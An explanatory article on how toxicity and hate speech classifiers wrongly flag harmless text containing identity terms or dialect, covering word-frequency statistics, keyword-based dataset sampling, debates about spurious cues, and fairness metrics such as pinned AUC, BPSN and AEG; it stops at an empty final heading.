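# How abuse classifiers mistake identity terms and dialect for abuse, and how large the effect is

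## What does an abuse classifier do, and when is a cue spurious?

An abuse classifier is a computer model that takes in a text and returns a score or a label for toxicity, abuse or hate speech. Nobody writes out rules for it. People first label thousands of example texts as abusive or harmless, and a training procedure then adjusts the model until its scores match their labels as closely as possible. Newspapers, forums and social media companies use these models because their users post far more than any staff could read. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, machines now make most moderation decisions. (The Board is an independent body that reviews how Meta enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram.)

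These classifiers miss some abuse and flag some harmless text. Many of the harmless texts they flag contain a word for a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", or use a dialect or a community's slang. These wrongful flags therefore largely affect people who already receive a lot of abuse and whom moderation ought to protect.

### From a comment to a decision

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of their own toxicity classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online harassment and similar threats. Suppose someone posts the sentence as a comment under a news story, and it scores 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical classifier computes that score from the words alone, without information about who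 wrote them, to whom, or what came before.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's public service, correspond neither to the severity of a comment nor to the amount of agreement among the people who label it. A score of 0.85 therefore does not reliably mean that a comment is "85% toxic" or that 85% of readers would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mixture that hardly any real forum resembles.

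To act on the score, a website needs a threshold, the value above which it flags a text. The comment plugin described on the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* page has a default threshold of 0.8, and it warns the writer and rejects any comment that scores higher. At 0.8 the plugin rejects the example comment, but if the site's owner raises the threshold to 0.9, the comment stays, even though the model is the same. Researchers also have to choose a threshold when they turn scores into labels. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked a value such as 0.7 without reporting it.

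Rejecting a comment is one of several possible actions. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists three gentler ones: a site can give feedback to the person typing, help moderators find comments to review, or let readers filter what they see. A moderation queue may not need a threshold, since software can sort comments by score. The Oversight Board warns of a harsher outcome, in which wrongful removals by fast automated systems add up as violations on a user's record until the platform disables the account.

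### Toxicity, abuse and hate speech

What counts as an error depends on the label the classifier has learned. Toxicity is usually the broadest label. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, a definition that does not mention groups. Hate speech is narrower. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a study of toxicity labels, defines it as discriminatory language towards a group or a person on grounds such as race or religion, so it always has a target. Calling a Wikipedia editor an idiot is toxic but is not hate speech. A courteous paragraph arguing that members of some religion should lose the vote could well be hate speech, and a model that has mostly learned to detect rudeness may miss it.

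Papers differ on how "abuse" relates to hate speech and toxicity. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats "abusive" and "offensive" language as umbrella terms that both include hate speech, with "abusive" more strongly implying intention. It separates hate speech from personal attacks, which target an individual and may have nothing to do with that person's identity. *Something Just Like TRuST* instead divides toxicity into abusive language, hate speech and sexual harassment, and notes that much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

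This looseness affects the error counts. If researchers test a toxicity classifier on a dataset labelled for hate speech, every ordinary insult that the classifier correctly flags as rude counts as an error. The definition on a provider's website can also differ from the one in its labelling instructions. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to affect the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions to labellers required only one of the two.

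### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive. The counts in this example are invented, but the proportion of abuse is realistic. Dixon and colleagues tested their models on 31,866 Wikipedia discussion comments, of which 9.6% were labeled "toxic".

| Comments | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
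| Harmless comments containing "gay" (part of the row above) | 20 | 30 | 50 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and there are 45 of them. A false negative is an abusive text that it lets pass, and there are 20. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The FPR is 40% among the 50 harmless comments with the word "gay" and about 3% among the other 850. The overall FPR can be low even when the FPR for a small set of comments is very high, because a small set has little effect on the overall rate.

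The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. Here 45 of the 125 flagged comments are harmless, so that share is 36%, seven times the FPR. Companies tend to publish the second kind of figure. Social Media Today reported that, for the third quarter of 2025, Meta put the share of correct removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Those figures cover every sort of rule violation, and users posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals. Without a breakdown by group or dialect, readers can't tell from these figures whether the mistakes affect some users more than others.

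Both kinds of figure change with the threshold, but a third measure, the AUC, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If two abusive texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.1, the abusive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the uncorrected models of Dixon and colleagues had an excellent average AUC of 0.960, even though they misjudged harmless sentences with the word "gay". Researchers have had to devise separate measures to detect this kind of failure.

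### What makes a cue spurious

A cue is any feature of a text that changes the classifier's score, such as a word, a spelling or a grammatical construction. It is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but does not make a text abusive. For example, "I am a gay man" is harmless, while "gay people are gross and universally terrible", which follows a sentence pattern that Dixon and colleagues wrote for their tests, is abusive. Replacing "gay" with "tall" leaves the first sentence harmless and the second insulting, so the word "gay" does not determine whether either sentence is abusive.

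However, relying on "gay" improved the model's match with the labels, because people had used the word so often in abusive comments. A spurious cue like this can predict labels well across a whole collection of texts and still be wrong about a single text.

Other words are harder to sort. A slur is evidence of hostility in most settings, but members of the targeted group may use it among themselves without hostility (linguists call this a reclaimed slur), and a model that cannot tell who is speaking has little evidence for telling the two uses apart. Whether a swear word is a spurious cue depends on the label. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, gives language models definitions that allow a text to be neutral only if it "does not contain any bad language". Under that rule, a classifier that flags a friendly message containing a swear word is correct, but under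 a hate speech label the same flag would be a false positive and the swear word a spurious cue. So a low error rate may mean that the classifier is good, or that the definition already counts the disputed texts as abuse.

### Text about a group and text by its members

A classifier can mistake harmless text for abuse because of what the text mentions or how its author writes. The text may contain an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "Muslim" or "woman") or a personal name that suggests such a group. It may also be written in a dialect or in slang, even if it is about football or the weather. Dixon and colleagues considered only words in the text because whoever runs a classifier seldom knows the writers' demographics.

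The two cases need different tests. For an identity term, a researcher can swap "gay" for "straight" in an otherwise identical sentence and compare the scores; any difference must come from the word. Dialect can't be tested by swapping one word because it shows in grammar, spelling and vocabulary at once, and translating a post into standard English may also change its tone. Researchers therefore often take real posts, estimate from the wording how likely each is to be in the dialect, and check whether the classifier flags harmless posts more often when that likelihood is higher. Someone must first decide which posts are harmless, and they can be wrong. A classifier may pass the first test and fail the second, so a good result with identity terms is no evidence about dialect. Some texts belong to both cases. For example, "I am a gay man" mentions a group and was presumably written by one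 of its members.

The most studied dialect is African American English (AAE), which many African Americans and some other people speak. It has its own grammar. For example, "She be singing" means that she sings regularly, not that she is singing now. The *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English. A verb form such as "be singing" carries no hostility, so if it raises a toxicity score, it is as spurious a cue as the word "gay".

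### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues note that every toxicity classifier is biased by design, because it should rate toxic comments above the rest. Unintended bias is a difference in performance that the task does not call for. Under their working definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They reserve the word "unfair" for the effect on people once the model is in use.

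Their example is a model that scores comments containing the word "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic. If a site deletes everything above the threshold, the bias harms people who want to discuss subjects that require the word, because they can hardly do so. Another site may have moderators review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" are then reviewed and published first, which puts people who did not use the word at a disadvantage. A third site also sorts comments for review but publishes them in one batch, so the bias may not affect any author.

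This is a thought experiment, and its last case assumes that moderators judge each comment for themselves. If they trust a high score and reject comments without much reading, the batch system harms the same people as automatic deletion. The distinction is still valid, and it means that a measured bias doesn't prove harm by itself. A high FPR for one group of texts describes a model at a given threshold, and whether it leads to harm depends on what the site does with the flag.

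### Perspective API

Much of the evidence on these errors concerns Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. An API lets one program call on another, so a website can send a comment to Google's computers and get scores back. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes the service as joint work with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. It is free, covers 18 languages, and scores toxicity and narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. At its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues, it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman says that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have used Perspective to measure how toxic their models' output is, and that developers can also use it to remove toxic text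 from training data.

Researchers adopted Perspective for similar reasons of price and convenience. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 evaluated it, 140 used it as a measuring instrument or a filter, and 18 were critiques. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A measurement of Perspective's bias therefore describes only the model as it was on the date of the test. Jigsaw also did not document who labelled its training data, so outsiders can measure a disparity but cannot trace it to its source. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because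 Jigsaw published so much about it, and that the volume of criticism does not show it to be worse than closed competitors.

Jigsaw is ending the service, which will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move elsewhere. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. On the message board of Discourse, a maker of forum software, site owners are advised to switch to general-purpose language models.

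After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the published tests on the live model. To preserve some record of it, Hartmann and colleagues have released the model's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. One possible successor, the open classifier Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's own public datasets, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Other possible successors are guard models, which are language models trained to screen text for harmful content. They take a written definition of what to flag along with the text, so whoever writes the instruction chooses the definition.

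## How does a word for a group become evidence of abuse?

An abuse classifier learns to link "gay" with abuse from its labelled examples. The strength of that link depends mainly on how often the word occurs in toxic comments compared with harmless ones.

### From word counts to a probability

Dixon and colleagues compiled a list of 51 identity terms and searched for them in their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. The chance that a comment with "gay" is toxic also depends on the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in their test set. The training data probably had about the same share, since it came from the same source.

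Take 100,000 such comments. Of these, 9,600 are toxic, and 3% of the toxic ones, or 288, contain "gay". The word occurs in 500 comments altogether, so about 58% of the comments that contain it are toxic. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

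The likelihood ratio also measures the strength of the evidence. It is the word's frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in harmless ones. "Gay" occurs in 212 of the 90,400 harmless comments, or 0.23%, so its ratio is about 13. A ratio of 1 would mean that the word carries no information about toxicity.

The first two columns of figures below come from Dixon and colleagues. The other two follow from Bayes' rule with a toxic share of 9.6%.

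| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 13 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 8.7 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 5.9 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 3.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 2.2 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% | 2.2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% | 1.3 |
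| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% | 1.0 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | 0.6 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | 0.3 |

Comments containing "muslim" are toxic 19% of the time, twice the overall rate, while those containing "feminist" are toxic about as often as comments overall. The published percentages look rounded to one significant digit, so the true figure could be between about 44% and 75% for "gay" and between about 10% and 25% for "muslim". The figures for some rarer words are based on only a few comments. The published frequencies imply that "bisexual" appears in about 38 training comments, perhaps one of them toxic, so its low figure means little.

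### From a probability to a weight

Naive Bayes, the simplest kind of text classifier, multiplies the overall odds that a comment is toxic by the likelihood ratio of each word in it.

Most classifiers learn by correction instead. The training procedure compares the model's score for each comment with the human label and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. If a toxic comment scores too low, the procedure raises the weights of all the words in it, including those unrelated to the insult. If a harmless comment scores too high, the procedure lowers the weights of its words. An ordinary word occurs in about nine harmless comments for every toxic one, so training has many chances to reduce a weight that is too high. It has fewer chances for "gay", relative to the word's toxic uses, because the frequencies imply roughly 370 toxic training comments and only 270 harmless ones.

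A neural network can in principle do better, because it takes neighbouring words into account. The models that Dixon and colleagues trained could have learned to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse next to "gross" but not next to "man". But training produces such a distinction only if the model's total error is much higher without it, and mistakes on 270 harmless comments among 127,820 add very little. Dixon and colleagues blame the overgeneralisation on this lack of any "error signal".

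Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data also tended to be short, and the models were sensitive to length, so both the word "gay" and the shortness of "I am a gay man" raise its toxicity score. Suppose that 20% of very short comments are toxic (an invented figure) and that "gay" is as strong a cue in them as in other comments. A very short comment containing "gay" then has a 76% chance of being toxic, compared with 58% for comments of all lengths that contain the word.

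The design of the model also matters. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained several neural networks on tweets labelled for sexism. Some of the networks started from pretrained word vectors, lists of numbers learned from a large body of unlabelled text that place words with similar uses close together. A weight learned for one word can therefore carry over to its neighbours. The vectors improved accuracy but also tended to widen the gap in errors between sentences with male and female words. Architectures that pick out the most telling words in a text tended to widen the gap too, such as networks with max-pooling (which keeps only the strongest response to each pattern) or self-attention (which gives some words more influence than others). Park and colleagues suggest that a mechanism good at finding informative words also finds misleading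 ones.

Neither effect was consistent on a second dataset of about 60,000 tweets, where all the models had much smaller gaps. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to the dataset's size, balance of labels and more systematic collection. The vectors and the architecture seem to amplify skew in the labelled data, so they add little when the skew is small.

### Collecting abuse by keyword

The Wikipedia comments were a fairly broad sample, but many datasets are narrower because abuse is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones. Researchers therefore collect posts by searching for topics and words that attract abuse, and whatever else is common in those posts also enters the data.

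The best-known example is the dataset from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which was built from 17 search terms. One of the terms was "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants received many sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. In the sexist tweets, "#mkr" was the third most frequent term, after "not" and "sexist", and "kat", the name of a contestant, was the fifth.

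Waseem and Hovy then trained a simple classifier on fragments of up to four letters. Among the five fragments that pointed most strongly to sexism were "ka" and "kat". The name "Kat" had become a cue because many tweets about one woman on one programme were labelled sexist, some of them over an outside reviewer's objection. Both fragments also appear in "skateboard". The strongest cues for racism were nearly all pieces of "Islam" and "Muslim", and Waseem and Hovy point out that nobody can discuss Islam without using these words.

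They had a good reason for searching this way. A search for "muslims" also returns harmless tweets, including one they quote that opposes a ban on Muslim immigration, and a classifier needs such examples. Problems arise when there are too few of them. They acknowledged a "sampling effect", and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) later confirmed that most of the tweets labelled sexist concern the show.

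Wiegand and colleagues found another topic in the same data, the suitability of women as football commentators. They ranked words by how exclusively each occurs in abusive tweets, and "commentator" came first, "football" third and "announcer" fourth. "#mkr" was not in the top ten, presumably because the data also contain many harmless tweets about the show. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, nearly all the top words were swear words, insults and slurs.

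To test how this affects a classifier, they trained one on the data of Waseem and Hovy and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. They read the tweets and judged at most 5% abusive, so the false positive rate was at least 68%. None of these words names a social group. The process that turns "gay" into a cue for abuse works on any word that the collection ties to abuse, and identity terms are exposed to it because people use them in abuse so often.

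Other datasets link different words to abuse. In one where 14% of the posts are abusive, Wiegand and colleagues found that almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, a likelihood ratio of nearly 24. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were also strong cues, because of the old slander that Jews control the American media. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic first names such as "Nahid" correlated strongly with abuse. Dialect can become a cue in the same way. Davidson and colleagues explain that an earlier dataset contains too much African American English because some of the search terms were especially common among its speakers on Twitter.

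A few authors can also account for most of the abuse in a collection. Wiegand and colleagues report that two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can then score well by recognising the subjects and phrases those accounts use most.

Sampling's share of the difference between datasets is less certain, because Wiegand and colleagues compared collections from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, which also differ in style and subject. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew samples of 20,000 posts from one source at a time, some at random and some by topic. Classifiers were worse at detecting abuse in the topic samples, but the overall differences were smaller than those between the original datasets. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of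 the text can matter more than the sampling. They did not test for false alarms on harmless posts about a topic, so their findings do not contradict the football result.

### Why the usual test misses the fault

Developers normally set aside part of the labelled data before training and test the finished model on it. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but it does not expose a skew in the data, because the part set aside has the same skew.

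The Wikipedia figures show how little the fault affects the score on such a test. An estimated 160 of the 31,866 comments in the test set contain "gay", 92 of them toxic and 68 harmless. A model that flags every comment with the word would make 68 errors, while one that flags none of them would make 92, so the first scores better. Its 68 wrongful flags add less than a quarter of a percentage point to the overall false positive rate.

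A classifier can score much lower on data from another source. Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the Waseem and Hovy data, and it had an F1 score of 80.5 on tweets from the same collection but between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abusive posts that the model finds.) A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments dropped only from 88.2 to 85.8 when tested on the broader Twitter sample. Differences in what each team counted as abuse probably explain some of the larger drop. But deleting 25 topic words, such as "football", from the Waseem and Hovy data also lowered the score on that data from 80.5 to 74.7, which suggests that part of the original score came from recognising topics rather than abuse.

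Collecting more texts in the same way does not fix the problem either. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple model of how the bias arises. Suppose a word is equally common in abusive and harmless texts, but a collector discards each harmless text containing it with probability *r*. The abusive share of the remaining texts with that word is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is one half if nothing is discarded and two thirds if half of the harmless ones are. This share does not depend on the number of texts, so a larger collection only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted share.

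### Is the cue really spurious?

Although "gay" is a spurious cue, it does correlate with the toxic label. In the Wikipedia collection, 58% of comments containing the word are labeled toxic, so raising the score for those comments is correct for a classifier that cannot use the context.

The inference is right only as long as the mix of comments stays the same. On a forum for gay readers, the word may be equally common in toxic and harmless comments, in which case it doesn't help tell them apart. If 5% of the comments there are toxic, a classifier that still multiplies the odds by 13 will estimate a 40% chance of toxicity for every comment containing the word.

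Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse what the word contributes. In their example, "amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but a competent reader would not decide on that word alone, since the sentence may be negated or sarcastic. They concede that the correlation is useful to anyone who just wants to sort real reviews. But they want to test whether a machine understands the text, and for that purpose no word should predict the label by itself.

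By this standard, "idiot" is as spurious a signal of abuse as "gay", and the remedy is to balance the data for every word. Gardner and colleagues suggest editing examples by hand so that about half of the edits reverse the label. "Gay people are gross" might become "gay people are great" in one copy and "gay people are awful" in another. If every edit reversed the label, a word correlated with abuse in the originals would be correlated with non-abuse in the edited copies. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits reversed the label a little under half the time, almost all the word correlations disappeared from the edited versions. In film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the correlations remained. The proof for this advice assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic for human editors.

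*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) raises two objections to balancing. First, if only single words are balanced, a model can still rely on pairs of words, and then on longer combinations once pairs are balanced, but balancing every combination leaves nothing from which to learn the task. Second, the goal may not be desirable, because readers often lack context and need a default interpretation, and a model without any such defaults would be worse at understanding language. The paper instead proposes giving models more context and letting them abstain when it is missing, which in moderation could mean passing the comment to a person.

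*Competency Problems* includes a statistical test for words that predict a label. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) ran this test on a hate speech dataset. The highly ranked words included "trash", but also "is" and "the", so a developer couldn't tell from the list what to fix.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that are confused in the term "spurious". A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if it would stay the same when someone replaced that word and left the rest of the text alone. Neither property implies the other. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "film" leaves "the pizza was amazing" just as positive. "Amazing" also predicts praise, and replacing it with "greasy" does change the label.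 A negation such as "isn't" may predict nothing on average and still reverse the label of a particular sentence.

Eisenstein would direct remedies at the harmful cues, which are those that help predict the label even though changing them should not change it. For a toxicity classifier, these include "gay", "football" and "kat", but not "idiot", which the classifier ought to use. This makes the remedy narrower. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain "football" or "commentator", since few of them will be sexist. Counting words can't determine which cues are harmful, so somebody who knows the task has to decide which changes should leave the label the same.

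This account seems more useful to anyone who runs a classifier, since it keeps the cues that real abuse provides. But whether even an identity term should count as evidence depends on the label. "Gay people are gross and universally terrible" is still toxic with "tall" in place of "gay", but it is no longer hate speech, because definitions of hate speech don't protect tall people as a group. The group word is therefore part of what makes the sentence hate speech, although it is never enough by itself.

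Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show why this matters for remedies. They distinguished cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that are necessary but not sufficient, and tested both on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant cue was a pair of exclamation marks they planted in the data, and the necessary one was the overlap in wording between the two sentences. With balanced labels, a model trained only on examples with the exclamation marks did about as well on examples without them. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Erasing the overlap from the model's internal representation also cut its accuracy sharply, while erasing the exclamation marks reduced it little.

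If the result carries over to abuse, developers can safely make a toxicity classifier ignore "gay", but a hate speech classifier that ignores it will miss some hate speech. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) similarly found that different kinds of spurious cue need different treatment in English hate speech data from four platforms.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder, because replacing the slur with a neutral word may change the label if the writer is outside the group but leave it unchanged if the writer belongs to it.

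## How is this bias measured?

An ordinary test set has too few harmless comments about any one group to show whether a classifier misjudges them. Researchers therefore assemble test sets with many texts about each group and compare the classifier's scores or errors across groups. They use several metrics for this comparison, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

### Template tests

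Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", producing 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so a model that rates the sentences with "gay" as more toxic than those with "Canadian" must be reacting to the word. The correct labels are hardly in doubt, because each sentence is plainly toxic or harmless.

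Real comments are longer and less direct than template sentences, and a template test covers only the terms that somebody listed. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) instead used 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters judged how toxic the comments were, and for 450,000 of them also marked which groups the text referred to. People can recognise references that a word list would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Two versions of Perspective did worse on these comments than on templates, and their results varied more between groups, though the groups with the worst results were much the same. A bad result on a template test is therefore good evidence of bias, but a good result is only weak evidence that a classifier is unbiased on real comments.

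Testing on real comments also has a weakness, because the measures treat the raters' labels as correct. If raters wrongly label harmless comments about a group as toxic, the classifier's flags on those comments count as correct, and the measured bias shrinks.

### Error rates at one threshold

The simplest comparison uses the false positive rate. Dixon and colleagues computed it for the whole template set (FPR) and for the sentences with each term *t* (FPR_t), and then added up the differences. They did the same with the false negative rate (FNR), the share of toxic texts that the classifier does not flag:

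False positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = Σ_t |FNR − FNR_t|

Both sums are zero if the classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate for every term, a fairness standard called equality of odds. Suppose a test has three terms with equal numbers of harmless sentences, and the FPR is 40% for "gay", 15% for "Muslim" and 5% for "Canadian". The overall FPR is 20%, and the sum is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40. "Canadian" adds three times as much to the sum as "Muslim", although the classifier flags harmless sentences about Canadians less often than average. The sum doesn't show which terms are affected or in which direction.

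The sum also grows with the number of terms. Dixon and colleagues report a false positive figure of 74.13 for their uncorrected model. Each of the 50 terms can add at most 1 to the sum, so the figure presumably combines the model's ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

The threshold is another difficulty. The scores below are invented. The "subgroup" is the set of texts that mention one particular group, and the "background" is all the other texts.

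| | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Subgroup | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.9, 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier flags both harmless subgroup texts and neither harmless background text, so the gap in false positive rate (FPR) is 100 percentage points. At 0.6 the gap is 50 points. At 0.85 it is zero, but the classifier misses all the abuse in the background and catches all of it in the subgroup. Dixon and colleagues chose the threshold at which the two error rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments, but a website may well choose another. If a site has already chosen its threshold, the FPR at that threshold is still the most direct measure of who is wrongly flagged.

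### Measures that need no threshold

The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. In this example, it is 1.0 within the subgroup, since both toxic texts score higher than both harmless ones, and it is also 1.0 within the background. But these separate AUCs don't show that a harmless subgroup text (0.75) scores higher than a toxic background text (0.7), so no single threshold classifies all eight texts correctly.

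Dixon and colleagues showed that measuring AUC within each group can miss this bias. In a simulation with comments about "tall", "average" and "short" people, they gave the "short" comments higher scores throughout. The AUC was 0.93 within each group but only 0.79 for all the comments together. To find the affected group, they introduced the pinned AUC, the AUC on a mix of equal numbers of texts from the subgroup and texts drawn at random from the whole collection. It was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short".

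In the eight-text example, the four background texts can serve as the random sample. The mixture then has four harmless and four toxic texts, which make 16 harmless-toxic pairs. One pair is in the wrong order, so the pinned AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

Largely the same team later advised against using pinned AUC on ordinary data. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template set, which left 1,136 of the 1,514 sentences with that word. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. For the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made the model seem less biased even though only the test data had changed.

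The reason is that the pinned AUC is a weighted average of four other AUCs. The harmless text in a pair can come from the subgroup or the background, and so can the toxic text, which makes four combinations. Each combination counts in proportion to its number of pairs:

Pinned AUC = Σ (pairs in the combination ÷ all pairs) × AUC of the combination

In the example, the four AUCs are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, with four pairs each. The 0.75 comes from pairing harmless subgroup texts with toxic background texts. With fewer harmless subgroup texts, these pairs make up a smaller share of the total, so the weighted average rises. Deleting one of the two harmless subgroup texts at random raises the pinned AUC from 0.94 to about 0.96 on average.

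This does not affect the results that Dixon and colleagues published, because for every term, half of their template sentences were toxic. Real comments are rarely so balanced. In the collection of forum comments, raters judged 28% of comments about gay and lesbian people toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

The remedy is to report the parts separately. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic.

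| Measure | Harmless texts from | Toxic texts from | A low value indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The model confuses abuse and harmless text within the group | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC | subgroup | background | Likely false positives in the group | 0.75 |
| BNSP AUC | background | subgroup | Likely false negatives in the group | 1.0 |

For the BPSN AUC, the harmless subgroup text at 0.5 scores below both toxic background texts, while the one at 0.75 scores below the toxic text at 0.8 but above the one at 0.7, so three of the four pairs are in the right order. Each measure uses only one set of harmless texts and one set of toxic ones, so adding or removing texts at random from either set does not systematically change the result. On templates with "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which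 is worse than chance.

All three AUCs respond only to shifts large enough to put texts in the wrong order. If the harmless subgroup text at 0.75 scored 0.65 instead, all three would be 1.0, even though harmless subgroup texts would still score far above harmless background texts. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap (AEG), which compares harmless texts with harmless texts and toxic with toxic:

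Negative AEG = ½ − P(a random harmless background text scores higher than a random harmless subgroup text)

The positive AEG applies the same formula to toxic texts. It also equals the area between a curve and the diagonal. The curve plots the share of toxic texts flagged in the background against the share flagged in the subgroup at every threshold, and the two shares are equal on the diagonal. An AEG can range from −0.5 to 0.5. It is zero if neither set tends to score higher, and positive if the subgroup's texts tend to score higher. Both AEGs are at the maximum of 0.5 in the example, and they stay there if the score of 0.75 drops to 0.65.

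However, the AEG can exaggerate a difference. It too depends only on the order of the scores, so it would again be 0.5 if every harmless background text scored 0.10 and every harmless subgroup text scored 0.11, a difference few sites would notice. Borkan and colleagues therefore treat differences in the AUCs as a likely problem and differences in the AEG as a possible one.

None of these measures detects every kind of difference. In one of their simulations, the subgroup's scores were more spread out than the background's but had the same averages. All three AUCs were 1.0 and the gaps were nearly zero. A site with a fairly low threshold could still flag more of the subgroup's harmless texts, because some of them would score unusually high.

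### Swapping one word

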